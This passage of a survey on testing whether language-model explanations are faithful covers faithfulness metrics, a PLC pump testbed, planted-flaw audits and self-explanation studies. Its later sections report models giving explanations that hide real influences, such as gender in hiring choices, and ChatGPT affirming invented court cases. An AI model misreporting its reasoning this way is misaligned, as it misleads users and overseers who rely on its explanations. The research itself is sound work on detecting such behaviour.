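| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Filler Tokens was the only metric that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models, but it still ranked about a quarter of these pairs wrongly. Most of the other metrics were close to chance on average.

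Simulatability scored 0.50 mainly because it rarely distinguished the two explanations. It recorded only whether a small language model predicted the answer correctly with and without the explanation, so most pairs tied. In the first version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, and simulatability scored 0.013 on fact-checking with Qwen. The published score is 0.501, which implies that about 98% of those pairs were ties. This poor result is for one coarse version of simulatability, and a test with many predictions per explanation could do better.

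Graded scores also helped on fact-checking with Qwen, where the Filler Tokens metric scored 0.83 when it used the change in probability and 0.50 when it used only whether the answer changed.

### What Filler Tokens may be detecting

The success of Filler Tokens is less convincing than it first appears. Zaman and Srivastava found that it did even better on most tasks when they replaced the whole explanation with three dots. On fact-checking, its score with Qwen rose from 0.83 to 0.95. But the three dots are the same for both explanations, so the probability after the replacement should also be the same. The ranking then depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. This would explain why they got almost identical results with stars or dashes.

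The edited fact is in the prompt, and the unfaithful explanation usually contradicts it. The metric may therefore be detecting this contradiction rather than a false account of the model's reasoning. If so, it should do worse when the edited fact isn't in the prompt.

The second editing method, MEMIT, allows a partial check because it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. With MEMIT, the Filler Tokens score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on object counting, even though the edits worked better there than the prompt edits had. It also fell to 0.50 on fact-checking, but many of those edits had failed. On analogies it rose from 0.56 to 0.77, which doesn't fit the suspicion. The evidence is mixed and comes from only one model.

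Filler Tokens' lead also depended on the model's size and the source of the explanations. On fact-checking, it scored 0.58, 0.69 and 0.54 with the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Paraphrasing did better at the largest size, scoring 0.76. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and Paraphrasing ranked first overall. However, those explanations often omitted the edited facts, so it was less clear which one in each pair was faithful.

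Zaman and Srivastava could not test every metric. The word-insertion test and Phi-CCT both need a new explanation after each insertion, so neither can score a fixed pair. Phi-CCT also gives one score for a whole dataset instead of one for each explanation. Siegel and colleagues' proofs show that unrelated mentions can't produce a good Phi-CCT, but they don't show how often a faithful explanation would get the better score.

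### Comparing claimed effects with measured effects

Other metrics, like the one in *Walk the Talk?*, compare the effect an explanation implies a concept has with the concept's measured effect. For example, to measure how a job applicant's gender affects a model's assessment, the experimenter changes the gender in the application.

The difficulty is deciding what else in the text should change. If gender influences which jobs people get, changing an applicant's gender might also change the work experience in the application. For ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what the alternative version would have contained.

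Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, solve this by generating the texts from an explicit causal model:

1. Software chooses a value for each concept, using the values of the concepts that influence it and some random noise.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from those values, following a template and a description of the author.
3. To make the alternative version, the software sets one concept to a new value and recomputes every concept that depends on it. The noise, template and author stay the same, and GPT-4o writes the text again.
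4. The model under study reads both texts. The difference between its predictions is the reference effect.

This is the same kind of intervention as removing the pump's trip and rerunning the program. GPT-4o always produced the most probable next word, so random variation in its output did not affect the comparison.

| Dataset | Text | Pairs of texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | 1,317 | 351 |
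| Disease detection | Medical forum posts | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The methods produce a number for each concept's effect, not a written explanation. *Error distance* measures how far those numbers are from the reference effects, where 0 is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes had the larger effect on a prediction, where 1 is perfect.

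The best method looked for a similar existing text in which the concept had the new value, then compared the model's predictions for the two texts. It used a model trained on the task to judge similarity. The method had an average error distance of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Asking a language model to write the alternative text gave an error distance of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, where guessing the order would give about 0.5.

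On an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, texts written by language models had done better than matching. People had produced CEBaB's reference texts by editing short restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models were good at imitating those edits, which is not the same as working out how one concept affects the others.

When a faithfulness metric uses a language model to write the alternative inputs, the measured effect may be wrong if the edited text differs from what the causal model would have produced. The metric may then penalise a correct explanation.

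### Why known data are not enough

*LIBERTy* measures the tested model's response instead of assuming that it matches the causal model, because the researchers know how the text was produced but not how the tested model processes it. The two can differ greatly. In the workplace violence data, changing a nurse's age had an average effect of 1.15 on the outcome in the causal model, but only 0.76 on the predictions of DeBERTa, a model trained on those data.

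Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, had already warned against treating the design of a dataset as the true explanation of a network trained on it. They trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that highlighted the central objects would have been wrong about the network, even though it matched the design of the data.

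The researchers set the network's weights by hand. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and finds the most common of several preset colours in an image by counting pixels. The researchers know which pixels matter because they built the network to count them.

They then used it to check three metrics that change pixels and observe the output. *Insertion* adds pixels in order of their supposed importance, and *Deletion* removes them in that order. *Sensitivity-N* also compares the importance scores with changes in the output. The researchers ranked explanation methods by each metric and compared the rankings with those based on the known answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical:

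| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The second row imitates an ordinary trained network, which may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. Changing an unimportant pixel can then alter the output just because the image looks unfamiliar. Zaman and Srivastava suspect a similar problem with Early Answering, where the model has to continue from a sentence cut off in the middle.

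A controller avoids both problems. It runs its program directly, so training can't have produced a different rule, and the program defines an output for every combination of inputs. But having all those outputs defined also makes a controller an easy case for metrics that change inputs. A metric that fails on the pump controller is flawed, but one that passes could still fail on a neural network.

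### Running the check on a controller

The reference answers for the pump make it easy to write pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair gives only true causes, and the other includes a false one. The experimenter runs the metric on both and reports how often it ranks the true explanation higher, counting ties as half. Unlike Causal Diagnosticity, this test doesn't depend on whether an edit to a model worked.

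The two explanations should be similar in length and style, unless the aim is to test whether length skews the metric. Reporting results separately for each kind of mistake also helps, since a single average could hide that a metric never detects wrong scan numbers.

The pump at scan 5 provides a small example. Three of the 20 recorded input values would have changed the output if they had been different: Trip at scan 3, and Start at scans 4 and 5. The true explanation in every pair is "the trip at scan 3". One metric is recall, the share of influential inputs that the explanation names, which follows the logic of the word-insertion test. The other adapts Phi-CCT to a single explanation by measuring the correlation between influence and mention over all 20 values. The true explanation scores 0.33 on recall and 0.55 on correlation.

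| False explanation | Share named | Is the true one ranked higher? | Correlation | Is the true one ranked higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full tank at scan 4 | 0 | Yes | −0.10 | Yes |
| The trip at scan 3 and the full tank at scan 4 | 0.33 | Tie | 0.33 | Yes |
| All 20 input values | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Nobody pressed Start at scans 3, 4 or 5 | 0.67 | No | 0.61 | No |

(The correlation for "all 20 input values" is strictly undefined, because the explanation mentions everything. It counts as 0 here.)

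The share scores 1.5 out of 4 (0.375), which is worse than guessing, and the correlation scores 3 out of 4 (0.75). The correlation fails on the last pair because leaving out two causes lowers the true explanation's score more than adding Start at scan 3 lowers the false one's. Precision, the fraction of named causes that are correct, would rank all four pairs correctly, but this is guaranteed when only the false explanations contain false causes.

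Four pairs chosen to make a point can't measure a metric's reliability.

### Metrics that do not fit a controller

An experimenter can apply simulatability to a controller, or compare the claimed and measured effects of each input. They can also test a language model used as a judge. All three methods can score an explanation regardless of who wrote it.

Corruption tests don't work here because they need an answer from the model that wrote the explanation. The pump's program never reads the explanation, so the pump stays off even when the explanation is cut short or replaced with dots, and true and false explanations would always get the same score. CC-SHAP doesn't fit either. It compares how one model used its input for an answer and for an explanation, but here a program produces the output and a language model explains it.

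For the same reason, the word-insertion test and Phi-CCT don't apply in their original form, but both have close equivalents. The experimenter can change one of the controller's inputs, rerun the program and ask the explainer about the new output. The target recovery rate is how often the explanation names an input that changed the output. For the equivalent of Phi-CCT, the experimenter would also count how often the explanation names an input whose change made no difference.

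These versions still need a new explanation after every change, which is why Zaman and Srivastava could not test the originals. With a controller, a simple program could supply these explanations. One program would turn each new reference answer into a sentence, and another would do the same but add a false cause. A sound metric should score the first program higher.

To test corruption metrics, an experimenter could ask a language model to predict the pump's output and give its reasoning. Two programs that produce the same output for different reasons, such as the earlier pair that differ only in AND and OR, could serve as the edited facts. At scan 4, "the pump would have started if the tank had not been full" is true of the OR version and false of the AND version. But the reasoning would then be an explanation of the model's prediction, and the experimenter would have to assume that the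 model had followed the program in its prompt, because knowing the pump's logic doesn't show whether it did.

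## Whether results hold when the system is less transparent

People mostly need language models to explain systems whose logic they can't read, such as a plant whose source code has been lost or a trained neural network. To test whether scores on a transparent controller predict scores on such systems, an experimenter can hide more and more of a known controller from the explainer. The experimenter keeps the full program, which provides the reference answers.

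### Removing transparency in steps

| Step | What the explainer receives | What it has to do in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Program and trace | Everything | Nothing beyond following the rules |
| Trace only | Inputs and outputs | Infer the rules from examples |
| Signals hidden | A trace with columns missing | Recognise that the cause may not be in the record |
| Noise added | A trace with some wrong values | Decide which values to believe |
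| Learned controller | A trace from a trained network | Cope with rules that may be irregular |

*FIND* (2023), a benchmark of functions with known structure, provides a precedent. It makes the functions harder to describe through composition, bias, approximation and noise. The systems that describe them can only choose inputs and observe outputs.

The pump's trace also fits programs other than the real one. We can make 16 versions of the pump program by keeping the latch and including or omitting each of `AND NOT Stop`, `AND NOT Trip` and `AND NOT High` in the first line, and `AND NOT High` in the second. Eight versions reproduce the pump's five recorded outputs. All eight have the trip condition, because nothing else could have stopped the pump at scan 3.

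These eight programs give different answers about scan 5. In four of them, a full tank also clears the latch, so the only single change that would have turned the pump on is pressing Start at scan 5. In the other four, either removing the trip or pressing Start at scan 4 would also have worked. All eight give the same answer about scan 3, where removing the trip is the only single change that would have kept the pump on. For the trace-only step, an experimenter can therefore choose questions that have the same answer in every program that fits the trace, or give credit for recognising that the trace doesn't determine the answer.

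If the experimenter also hides the Trip column, the pump runs for two scans and stops for no visible reason. A two-scan limit on each run could explain the stop, as could an unrecorded signal. The full tank can't have stopped the pump, because High didn't become true until one scan later. A good answer would rule out the tank and leave the other possibilities open.

Noise can make a false explanation look correct. If the log wrongly records High as true at scan 5, the full tank appears to be enough to keep the pump off. The reference answer should come from the values the program actually received, and the question given to the explainer should state that the log may contain errors.

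A network trained to replace the program may learn a different rule. For five scans of the pump, there are only about a million possible input sequences, so software can compare the network with the program on all of them. If they always agree, the reference answers about inputs still hold. But the traces are then identical too, so an explainer that sees only traces has the same task as before. Using a network makes the task harder only if the network behaves less regularly than a program, or if the explainer receives the network's weights instead of readable code.

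### The argument for transfer

Gross and Spieker use their checkable environments to test a language model's reasoning. They take the results as an indication of how trustworthy the same model's explanations are when people use it to explain decisions in environments that have no formal model. Their data offer some evidence that results transfer between similar tasks, since the three language models ranked in the same order on the hard cases in six of the seven environments.

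Whether the results hold depends on what is missing in the new setting. Sometimes only a way to check the explanation is missing. For example, a refinery's control program may be too large for a verifier, but the explainer can still read the relevant code. The explainer then uses the same skill that the test measured, but Gross and Spieker acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to larger tasks.

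In other cases the explainer isn't given the rules and has to infer them before it can follow them. A test that supplies the rules doesn't measure that ability. An explainer that follows rules correctly 95% of the time but infers them correctly only half the time would have a sound basis for at most half of its explanations. A high score on the transparent controller therefore doesn't justify trusting the explainer on a hidden one.

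Failure is more informative, since explaining a hidden system usually requires both skills. The exception is a test with neutral names, which deliberately removes the knowledge of pumps and plants that might help an explainer in a real factory. A model that fails such a test reasons poorly about logic but might still recognise a common fault from its symptoms.

### A microprocessor as the easy case

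Neuroscientists face a similar question about their own methods, because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation that gave the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

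"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes disabling one transistor at a time in a simulated chip that ran three video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others. If a transistor's loss stops only Donkey Kong, it is true that the game would have run but for that loss. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would still be misleading, because it implements a simple function, such as addition, that the game happens to need.

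Other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to it. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (another storage element), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compresses all the activity into a few patterns recovered the clock signal, but not how the processor handles information.

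The researchers had perfect recordings and could change anything they liked, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures. They argue that the chip should be easier to understand than a brain because it has fewer parts, one type of transistor and no randomness. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, and concede that studying what single units respond to may be more justified in the brain, where areas are more strongly modular. A method could fail on the chip and still work on the brain, but somebody would have to show which difference between the two makes it work.

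### From rules to recorded behaviour

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, removed information much as the table describes. Their simulated robots search a building for victims. The researchers wrote the robots' strategies themselves, so they knew the correct explanations for the robots' behavior. A robot with the Rescue strategy clears rubble as soon as it finds some, while one with the Search strategy explores every room first.

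GPT-4 explained the robots' actions under three conditions. It received either the decision rules behind the action, taken from a decision tree trained to imitate the robot, or a sample of the robot's states and actions, or neither. The hardest cases were those in which both strategies would have led to the same next action. These are the shares of explanations that identified the strategy correctly in such cases, with 20 explanations per figure:

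| What GPT-4 received | Robot used Rescue | Robot used Search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of behaviour | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the rules, GPT-4 predicted that a rescue robot would perform rescues. It was often right when the robot did so and always wrong when it didn't. Averaging results across the two strategies would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to include controllers that behave unusually at every step.

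In a study with 29 participants, people did not significantly prefer explanations based on the robot's rules to less accurate ones based on its sampled behaviour, and they could not reliably spot invented facts. Some noticed that an explanation didn't match the robot's strategy but liked it anyway, because it might have been true of another robot.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested rule inference on its own. GPT-4o had to work out hidden list-processing programs, formal languages and equations from examples. It stopped improving after about 10 examples, while a statistical method designed for each task kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own test inputs. A fresh copy of the model that received the results of those tests as a finished record did worse than the copy that had chosen them. Experiments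 should therefore treat access to a system and access to its recordings as separate conditions.

GPT-4o is an old model by now. In the more recent *Trace2ST*, the researchers compared Claude's recovered PLC programs with the results of two methods that use no language model. Rule mining picks the best rules for when each output switches on and off. Automata learning builds a machine with numbered states and merges those that the data can't tell apart. The figures are the average share of scans in which every output matched:

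| Method | Recorded trace | New random inputs | Inputs that trigger rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule mining | 23% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Automata learning | 97% | 40% | 34% |
| Claude | 97% | 94% | 83% |

Automata learning and Claude look equally good on the recordings but differ on the new inputs. An automaton has no built-in way to measure elapsed time, so it needs 30 separate states for a three-second timer on a PLC with 100-millisecond scans, and one of the learned machines had 5,512 states. Claude could write a single timer. However, the automata learner was a textbook version, and one designed for timers might have done better.

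### A recovered program as an explanation

A program recovered from a trace is a kind of explanation that, unlike a paragraph of text, can be run. An engineer can remove the trip, rerun the program and see what it predicts. But the prediction may be wrong even if the program reproduced the recording perfectly. All eight programs that fit the pump's trace would get a perfect score for replaying it, including the four that incorrectly predict the effect of removing the trip.

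One of *Trace2ST*'s practice controllers had a timer set to 1.5 seconds. The recording showed only a minimum for the delay, and Claude assumed one second. The resulting program matched the recording exactly but got only 70% of scans right on new inputs. An explanation citing a one-second delay would have been false, although nothing in the recording contradicted it.

Testing on new inputs makes such errors easier to find, but can't rule them out unless it covers every input sequence. Even then, it would show only that the two programs behave the same way. Their lines and stored variables could still differ, as with the longer version of the pump's second line. A recovered program is therefore good evidence about which inputs mattered, but much weaker evidence about which line of the original to repair.

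The researchers also tried real controllers connected to a simulated power plant. Claude studied 24 hours of records and wrote rules for a pump and a valve. On 64 hours of unseen data, its valve rule accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the commands, and a different rule that the researchers had worked out by hand accounted for 98.4%. Both rules fit well, but at most one can be the controller's actual rule. The records did not include the controller's true inputs, so the researchers reconstructed them from other signals.

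A tampering alarm based on the recovered pump rule exposed the gap. It caught the one attack on the pump in the data but also raised 12 false alarms. All 12 occurred within one megawatt of a switching threshold, which suggests that the real controller used a filtered or unrecorded signal there.

### Explanations from process data and logs

Hidden signals are a more serious problem in chemical plants, where one fault can disturb dozens of measurements. In *FaultExplainer*, Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated plant with 53 variables and 15 faults of known cause. A statistical method detected 11 of the faults and picked the six variables that contributed most to each alarm. GPT-4o and o1-preview received the changes in those six variables and a description of the plant, then named three likely causes from a list of 15.

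GPT-4o's three answers included the correct cause, or one that the researchers considered indistinguishable from it, for 7 of the 11 faults, and o1-preview's did for 9. GPT-4o included the loss of one particular feed in its answer for all 11 faults. Giving the same three causes every time (faults 4, 5 and 8) would also have scored 7 under the same marking rule, so these scores are less impressive than they look. If only the first cause on each list counts, GPT-4o was right 4 times and o1-preview 5 times.

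Without the list of causes, both models named a correct or related cause for 8 faults. Accepting related causes is a looser standard, so this result doesn't mean the task was as easy without the list.

In one case that o1-preview got wrong, the temperature of a feed was varying at random, but none of the six variables the model was shown was directly related to that temperature. The model blamed a slow decline in the chemical reaction and gave a chemically coherent account of how this would have caused all six changes. An explanation that accounts for everything visible may still be wrong if the relevant signal is missing, so the prompt should allow the explainer to answer that it can't tell.

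In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in Train Control Software*, Hermawan, Bucaioni and colleagues found a similar gap between reasoning and results. They gave seven models 15 logs of failed software tests from the train maker Alstom. For each log, the models chose one of five causes and explained their choice. On average, they chose the right cause 32% of the time, but their reasoning scored 3.7 out of 5 for agreement with the experts' reasoning.

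One log ended while the test was waiting up to 10 seconds for a signal. A model concluded that the signal had arrived too late. It overlooked the recorded test duration of zero, which showed that the test had been aborted. The log contained the correct clue this time, but a familiar message elsewhere pointed to the wrong cause.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, diagnosed 10 of the 15 logs correctly. o3-mini came last with one, though Qiu and colleagues had found that it could identify the causes of all 34 bugs in their hardware designs. Rankings may therefore not carry over from one kind of diagnosis to another, but the evidence is weak because Qiu and colleagues allowed five attempts per bug, and 15 logs are too few for a reliable ranking. The reference answers are also less certain than ones computed from a program, because Alstom's experts worked them out by hand.

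Other work on logs often uses even weaker scores. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, lists studies that rely on ROUGE or BLEU, which measure how many words and phrases an explanation shares with a reference text. An explanation that matches the reference except for naming the wrong component would score well.

### Learned models with planted flaws

An experimenter can still know part of the correct answer about a trained model by deliberately adding a flaw to it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and made three flawed copies of each. In some copies, they reversed the effect of a risk factor. GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only their predictions.

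It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). Like the target recovery rate, this figure doesn't account for false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that software could check, 60% failed the researchers' test. Most of those were real patterns too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the model didn't do. A script that the researchers wrote with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws.

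GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. Its formulas accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the predictions of logistic regressions, but only 94.1% for neural networks. For a simpler formula fitted by the researchers, the figure fell by a similar amount, from 98.8% to 92.5%. The networks were therefore harder for both methods to describe, even though GPT-6 Astra had the same kind of access to every model.

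Access to the weights hardly helped. For the two unflawed networks, the formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) had already compared three conditions on simulated clinical networks: the weights in the prompt but no tools, a calculator with the weights, and a calculator with only the predictions. Liu and Yang report that the language model with the calculator did equally well with or without the weights. An explainer that can experiment on a system may therefore need less transparency than one that must work from a fixed recording.

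These networks have no memory, and nobody asked the model why a particular output occurred, so the results are encouraging only for describing a hidden system's general behaviour.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The decisive experiment would give the same explainers the same questions at every level of transparency, with reference answers from the same programs. The experimenter would rank the explainers at each level and calculate the correlation between each pair of rankings. If the ranking with the program shown closely matches the ranking with signals hidden, an easy test on a transparent controller can help people choose an explainer for an opaque one.

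Measuring the correlation requires enough explainers, because four would rank in the same order at two steps by chance one time in 24. With ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Including both tiny and leading models would make a high correlation almost certain, since the leading models do better at nearly everything. Comparing models of similar general ability, or adjusting for their scores on an unrelated benchmark, would be more informative.

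Unreliable scores would have the opposite effect. The experimenter can estimate each step's reliability by splitting its questions into two halves and comparing the results. The observed correlation is then roughly:

```
observed = true × √(reliability at step 1 × reliability at step 2)
```

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.63. A low correlation is therefore evidence against transfer only if both steps have enough questions to give reliable scores.

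The explainers' scores matter as well as their ranking. If every explainer falls from 90% with the program to 30% without some of the signals, the rankings could match even though none of them can be trusted. The experiment also needs a control for general knowledge, such as the one in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), where a language model has to judge a network from the instructions alone.

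No published study appears to have run the whole experiment. *Computation, not weight access* varies access but uses prediction networks without memory. Zhang and colleagues tested four language models with rules, behaviour or neither, but in the comparison that covered all four, they ranked the three conditions within each model instead of ranking the models against each other. The materials for a controller already exist, because *Trace2ST* released its traces and recovered programs, and the original programs are public. Somebody would still have to write the questions about causes, compute the answers and put the questions to at least ten explainers.

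## What the results say about a model's account of itself

A language model's answer depends on billions of weights that nobody can read as a program, so a model explaining its own answer never receives anything like the pump's two lines.

A model might have *privileged access*, which is information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. It could then explain itself better than it explains an external system such as a pump. Without such access, it has to guess its reasons from the text of the conversation, as an outside observer would.

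Training may also lead a model to misreport its own reasoning. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and few people would approve of a hiring recommendation that cites the applicant's gender. That pressure doesn't apply when a model explains why a pump tripped. A model could therefore describe controllers accurately but give misleading accounts of itself, even with equally good information about both.

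### Another run of the model

Sceptics doubt that privileged access is possible. Sarkar argues that a self-explanation is just another run of the model, and that nothing ensures this run draws on the process behind the answer. If information about that process isn't available to the model, the explanation cannot reflect it, even when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. As an example of the harm such explanations can do, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real and were told that they were.

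The argument assumes that the information is unavailable, which may not be true. Both runs use the same weights, and within one conversation a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) can also draw on the internal states it computed for earlier words. Experiments can test whether it uses those states when it explains itself.

Sarkar also expects a true explanation to refer to something like the training data, the weights or the network's activity. By that standard, "the trip at scan 3" would not explain the pump's behavior, because it leaves out the PLC's electronics. Yet Sarkar accepts LIME as a real explanation method, and LIME only measures how a model's output changes when its input changes. A self-explanation that reliably identified the influential inputs would be as useful as LIME.

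### Planting a rule in the model

One way to test self-explanation is to train a model to follow a known rule and then ask it what the rule is. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) used 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", for labelling strings of five words. They also altered the strings, for example by misspelling a word, to check whether a model followed the exact rule or only a similar one.

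In the first experiment, the models learned each rule from labelled examples in the prompt. These are the averages for each model's three best rules:

| Model | Labelled altered strings correctly | Picked the right rule from two | Stated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie, a smaller model | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 followed its rules almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state them, so the ability to follow a rule doesn't guarantee the ability to report it. GPT-4's success at stating its rules is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone could have worked out the rule from the examples in the prompt.

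In the second experiment, Sherburn and colleagues taught GPT-3 ten rules by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. It learned them well enough to label over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. But when they asked it to state the rules, it failed in all 200 cases, even though the prompts again included labelled examples. They then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one.

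GPT-3 is a very old model, and even a perfect score would have been hard to interpret. A model that behaves as if its rule were "contains 'lizard'" might use a slightly different one, and it might state the rule correctly only because that is the most likely way to continue the prompt.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed the examples from the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, for example floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always preferred the option with the higher score:

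```
score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + w3 × a3 + w4 × a4 + w5 × a5
```

Here a1 to a5 are the attributes' values, put on a common scale, and w1 to w5 are the weights. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights each model actually used from 5,000 new choices and asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The figures are correlations:

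| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original models and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so common sense about condos can't explain the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports. Those reports were informative but far from exact. Their correlation of 0.54 with the weights means that they accounted for about 29% of the variation, and the correlation of 0.74 after further training raises this to 55%. The training used half of the characters and the test used the other half, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Plunkett and colleagues report that the training also improved the models' accounts of preferences they had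 before any fine-tuning.

This is much better evidence of self-knowledge than GPT-4's success with examples in its prompt. But the models may have learned "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth and used that fact both to make choices and to explain them. The researchers take no position on whether the models introspect.

### Networks with a known computation

Fine-tuning controls what a model does but not how it does it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that controls both by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler lists the program's operations and the values each can take, converts each operation into a piece of the network, arranges the pieces in layers and sets the weights.

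One of their programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" and a later layer averages the marks. Of the 14 dimensions in the network's internal state, twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. A researcher can therefore check an explanation of this network variable by variable, as with the pump.

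A compiled network can't explain itself, because it can only run its program. Researchers can use it to test interpretability tools, or a separate language model that explains it. It is also tidier than a trained network, since every variable has its own dimensions. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their networks to make them more realistic, unneeded features disappeared and less important ones ended up sharing dimensions.

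A further difficulty is that more than one part of a network can produce the right output on its own. For example, a small network with two hidden layers of two neurons each can learn the logic gate XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. This network is small enough to test every *subcircuit*, meaning every selection of its neurons and connections. Several subcircuits give the right output for all four inputs, and adding noise or trying inputs far outside the normal range doesn't reliably single one out.

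The pump's short trace left eight possible programs because it covered so few situations. With XOR, the ambiguity remains even after testing all four inputs. A self-explanation could therefore predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism, just as a PLC program recovered from a trace could.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

For ordinary questions, nobody has planted a rule, so there is no reference answer to check the model's explanation against. Researchers used to add a misleading hint to the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint's influence. This test works only if hints change the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that hints often don't affect newer models and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

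Their replacement, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, is a form of simulatability. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. It does this once with the first model's explanation and once without. *Normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

```
NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
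```

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair of questions described real cases that differed in at most two features, which avoids the unnatural text that random word insertions can produce.

All 18 models' explanations helped predict their answers, with NSG between 11 and 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't score 100%. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, and its highest possible score was 78%, so inconsistent answers don't account for most of its shortfall from 100%.

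The average also doesn't show some bad failures. Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, which contradicted that principle.

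### Influences that explanations leave out

*Walk the Talk?* looks for such hidden influences directly. GPT-4o edits one concept in a question, such as a person's gender, and the researchers measure how much the tested model's answers change over 50 responses. They then check how often its explanations treat that concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a perfect score is 1:

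| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each set has only 30 questions, so the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. The individual cases are more informative. In one, GPT-3.5 chose between a male and a female applicant for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and still preferred the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the applicants' genders. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

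Another question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But both often chose the man who had asked for help when the question left out the details about wealth, even though the situation was no less ambiguous. Caution about social groups had evidently influenced their answers to the original question, but their explanations didn't mention it.

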